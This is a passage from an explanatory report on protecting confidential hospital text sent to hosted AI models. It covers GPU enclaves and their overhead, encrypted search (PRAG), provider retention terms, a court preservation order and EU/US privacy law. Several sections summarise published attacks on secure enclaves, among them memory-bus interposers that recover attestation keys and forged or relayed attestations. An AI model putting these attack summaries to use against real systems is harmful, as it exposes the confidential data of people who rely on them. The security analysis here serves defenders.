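Sources also disagree about whether data in the graphics processor's memory is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid write that it is, but *CloakLM* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's protected mode only controls access to that memory and leaves its contents unencrypted, because encrypting them would slow down every step of the model. If *CloakLM* is right, the hospital would depend on the access controls.

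### Speed and availability

Protected mode slows models only slightly if engineers configure it well. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, ran the same models on the same eight-processor machine with the protection on and off. Well-configured systems lost 1 to 3 per cent of their throughput with it on. They didn't test whether the protection works. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, gives an earlier measurement of the loss, which was under 7 per cent for a model with 8 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion.

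Most of the slowdown comes from communication between chips. Each instruction to the graphics processor took about 12 microseconds longer with protection on, and bundling many instructions removed most of that delay. Performance fell by 30 to 40 per cent with unsuitable software, and also when the model read long prompts and wrote short answers. A classifier fits this second case, since it reads nine reports and returns a word or two. The hospital would hardly notice the slowdown at 500 reports a month, but an organisation with millions of documents might.

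The largest providers have only recently begun to offer this. OpenAI announced on 25 November 2026 that it was testing Private Inference with a small group of customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it had introduced the wider programme in September. Cohere's version became public the same month. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how smaller companies such as Phala, NEAR AI and Venice already use enclaves as a selling point.

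Miller also reports that the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, a company that passes prompts on to many providers, then disconnected three of them. One was apparently Phala, which runs models only in enclaves. A secret can also escape through the program inside the enclave or through a reseller that handles the prompt before encryption, so this doesn't prove that anyone broke the hardware. Any of these leaks would still expose the hospital's text.

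### Physical attacks

An enclave is supposed to keep out even the company that owns the computer, but researchers have repeatedly shown that someone who can physically open the computer may be able to break into the enclave.

TEE.fail, an attack on secure enclaves, became public in October 2025. The attacker must control the operating system and insert a small device between a memory module and its slot. Inserting the device takes about three minutes, according to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025). Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built the equipment for less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000.

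The attack works because the processor always encrypts the same data at the same memory address to the same value. The device can't read the data, but it can detect when an encrypted value repeats. While signing an attestation, the processor looks up table entries chosen according to its secret key. Chuang and colleagues matched the encrypted values to the entries and recovered the key piece by piece. The Hacker News (2025) reported that some of the keys came from fully updated machines that Intel's system still classed as trusted.

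With such a key, an attacker can sign a false attestation on any computer. Chuang and colleagues used a borrowed NVIDIA attestation to pass the checks while running a language-model application with no protection. The hospital's software would have accepted that machine and sent it the reports. Intel told the researchers that a software update can't change the memory encryption in existing processors.

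*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a device, built from only $159 in parts, that makes memory ignore a command to store new data. The old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly, because the encryption cannot show how recent the data is. On Intel's protected machines, the researchers used the device to take control of the tables that decide which memory a machine can reach.

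They could then switch a victim's machine into debug mode, with a 50 per cent chance of success at each attempt, and copy its memory as readable text. Intel's stronger memory-protection setting prevents that version of the attack. But with either setting, an attacker could start a machine containing a backdoor and give it the attestation of a legitimate one.

Intel and AMD regard physical attacks as outside what their products should prevent, so customers have to trust whoever runs the data centre. This is a problem if the hospital wants protection from that company. Running the model in someone else's data centre helps, because the provider then controls the software but can't reach the hardware. For example, sol pbc uses Microsoft's cloud, so its customers need to trust Microsoft's physical security but not sol pbc's staff. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that an insider, a supplier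 or a government with legal powers might still get access.

### Attacks without physical access

Other attacks require only control of the host's software. In *Mior* (2026), researchers redirected the messages that AMD's security processor uses to set up its protections. The processor treated the setup as complete, even though the tables that guard memory had never been set up. A malicious host could then read a protected machine's memory or forge its attestation. *SKYFALL*, another attack on AMD processors, recovers data that a protected machine has left in the processor's cache. Manufacturers can often fix flaws like these with updates, so the hospital's software should reject old firmware.

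Attestation can also be genuine but come from the wrong computer. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden showed that an attacker can let the hospital check a legitimate machine and then divert the encrypted connection to another one. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp was among the affected systems.

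Enclaves are useful despite these attacks. An employee who can search ordinary logs can read a customer's prompts in seconds, whereas reading prompts inside an enclave takes a deliberate attack by someone with unusual access. Enclaves offer much weaker protection against a provider or government willing to mount such an attack.

### Searching encrypted documents with PRAG

Encryption can remove the need to trust hardware, at least while a company searches the archive. *PRAG* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers. RemoteRAG's cloud calculates with an encrypted query, but PRAG encrypts the archive too. Only the owner of the key can read the results.

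This suits similarity search because the similarity of two embeddings is a sum of products. If $q$ is the embedding of the new report and $d$ that of an old one, the server can calculate

$$\mathrm{Enc}(q) \cdot \mathrm{Enc}(d) = \mathrm{Enc}\Big(\sum_i q_i d_i\Big)$$

where Enc marks an encrypted value. The server gets an encrypted score without learning the new report, the old report or the score itself.

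Finding the highest score is harder, because the encryption supports addition and multiplication but not direct comparison. PRAG-I approximates each comparison with a polynomial, which uses only addition and multiplication. PRAG-II instead sends the encrypted scores back to the customer's computer, which decrypts them and sends the server instructions on where to search next.

The arithmetic also adds small errors, which can change the order of two documents with similar scores. If their true scores are 0.82 and 0.80, the order stays the same as long as each error is below 0.01. Li and colleagues choose encryption settings that keep the errors smaller than the score differences that matter.

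The table shows the results for an archive of 100,000 items and a search for the best ten.

| | PRAG-I | PRAG-II |
|---|---|---|
| Time to build the index | 398 seconds | 289 seconds |
| Time per search | 1.29 seconds | 7.91 seconds |
| Data exchanged per search | 4.1 megabytes | 78.5 megabytes |
| Recall | 72.45% | 74.45% |

PRAG is fast enough for a classifier that can wait a few seconds. Earlier encrypted systems took between 166 and 4,107 seconds per search in the same tests.

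The server can still see which encrypted items each search visits. A simulated attacker used these paths to recover 34.7 per cent of the links between similar items in the index. Li and colleagues reduced this to 1.1 per cent by adding fake searches and rebuilding the index after every 1,000 queries, which made searches 28 per cent slower. On that schedule, the hospital would have to rebuild its index every two months.

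### When the model has to read the text

After the search, the customer's computer decrypts the chosen documents and sends them to the language model as ordinary text. PRAG hides the archive from the company that stores it, but a hosted model's provider would still read all eight examples and the new report. The prototype also uses OpenAI's service to create the embeddings, so a hospital that copied it would send OpenAI the whole archive before PRAG encrypted anything. If the hospital ran the embedding model itself, it could run the search locally too and wouldn't need PRAG.

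The language model could in principle also run under homomorphic encryption, but it would need far more computation than the search. Comparing two embeddings of 384 numbers takes 384 multiplications, while a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 8 billion for every token it reads. Encryption makes each multiplication far slower, and a language model also needs operations that homomorphic encryption can only approximate with polynomials. It would be more practical to search the encrypted archive and send the decrypted results to a model in an enclave, but this again requires trusting the hardware.

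### What providers keep

A retention term limits how long a provider may store a prompt, but the provider still receives it. In 2025, OpenAI normally kept prompts sent through its API for up to 30 days to look for misuse. Google kept prompts sent through its paid Gemini API for 55 days. Anthropic normally kept prompts for 30 days, but could keep those it had flagged as breaking its usage policy for up to two years. That exception could affect reports in the hospital's violence category, because an automatic filter might flag one that quotes a death threat.

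OpenAI and Anthropic also offered approved business customers zero-retention agreements, under which they normally deleted the prompt once the model had answered. These agreements had exceptions for legal obligations and suspected serious misuse. They also didn't cover features that must keep data to work, such as those that store files or past conversations. A hospital with a zero-retention agreement could therefore lose its protection by turning on file storage.

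Both companies changed their offers in 2026. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI now combines zero retention with automated safety checks that don't require its staff to see the content. In September, Anthropic announced that business customers would be able to keep the stored data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's monitoring software would send any warnings to the customer instead of Anthropic's staff. The company planned to make this generally available later that autumn.

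Some companies don't think contractual promises are enough. In *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, Haslam (2026) describes a report that several large technology companies had limited their use of advanced models to protect confidential information.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

A court can also override a promise to delete. On 13 May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to look for copies of their articles in ChatGPT's answers. The order covered chats that users had deleted and ordinary use of the API.

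The preservation order didn't affect customers with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve. It also didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers. OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep the data it had already preserved. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

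If the hospital had been an ordinary customer in those months, its prompts could have stayed in storage long after the 30 days in its contract. The case had nothing to do with hospitals, so nobody at the hospital could have predicted this. Zero retention would have avoided the problem, but only if the provider had no copy when an order arrived.

### Redacted text in European law

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, applies to any information about a person who can be identified, but not to anonymous information. A redacted report can be either, and its status may differ between the hospital and the provider.

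The EU Court of Justice considered a similar situation in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the Board could link the codes to names. Some commenters complained that the Board hadn't told them about Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) agreed.

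The Court decided that coded data is personal data for a recipient only if the recipient has means it could reasonably be expected to use to identify the person. The Board could identify who wrote the comments, so for the Board they were personal data. It therefore had to tell people about Deloitte when it collected the comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone. The Court also held that a personal opinion is information about the person who expressed it.

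A European hospital that keeps its original reports would, like the Board, have to tell patients that an AI company receives the redacted versions. Nurses may also have rights over the reports they write, at least where they give their own opinions. Whether the redacted reports are personal data for the provider depends on what remains in them. The re-identification experiments with web-searching agents make it harder to argue that a detail such as the lighthouse is harmless.

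In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing a similar test into the regulation as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that couldn't reasonably identify the person, even if a later recipient could. The EU's data protection authorities objected in February 2026 that this went further than the Court's judgment and would weaken protection. The proposal has no legal force until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it, so the hospital should check its status before relying on it.

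### The two American routes

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, sets out two ways to de-identify a patient's record, and it no longer restricts the record once it is de-identified.

The Safe Harbor route requires the hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier relating to the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household. These identifiers include names, telephone numbers, record numbers, all parts of dates except the year, and most places smaller than a state. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify the patient from what remains. A redactor's default settings may not meet these rules. Rampart, for example, is designed to keep dates, towns and postcodes.

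Safe Harbor doesn't require the hospital to remove Dilys Penhale's name, because she is a member of staff, though European law would protect it. It is less clear whether the hospital must remove the mention of the lighthouse. Safe Harbor's list of identifiers ends with "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code", and official guidance gives the example of a patient whose occupation is president of a named university. The only person who ever kept a particular lighthouse could be just as easy to identify.

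The other route is Expert Determination. Someone with suitable statistical knowledge must conclude that the risk that the expected recipient could identify a patient is very small, and must document the analysis. The law sets no numerical limit for this risk. Useful details such as dates can remain, but the expert must consider what other information the recipient could reasonably obtain. An assessment based on a person searching by hand may be out of date now that an agent can search the web for a few dollars.

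US law also allows a hospital to send identifiable records to a provider that signs a business associate agreement. This contract makes the provider responsible for protecting the records, but the provider can still read them.

### Trade secrets and legal privilege

Neither privacy law protects information about the merger, because it isn't about a person. Trade secret law might protect some commercial plans, but both the EU and the United States require the owner to take reasonable steps to keep them secret. Sending a plan to a provider under a strict confidentiality agreement may meet that requirement, but pasting it into a service whose terms let the provider reuse it probably wouldn't. The hospital may also have promised its merger partner not to tell outsiders, in which case a prompt that mentions the merger could break that promise even if the provider deleted it at once.

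Legal privilege lets a client keep communications with a lawyer out of court, and sharing them with an outsider can end that protection. Whether an AI provider counts as an outsider depends on the country, the contract and whether the lawyer needed the service to give advice. Removing names doesn't answer that question, because privilege protects the advice itself. The government privilege that Larooij and Graus studied is similar. One deliberative sentence in their study suggests that an official announce a new child-care corps, and it contains no personal data.
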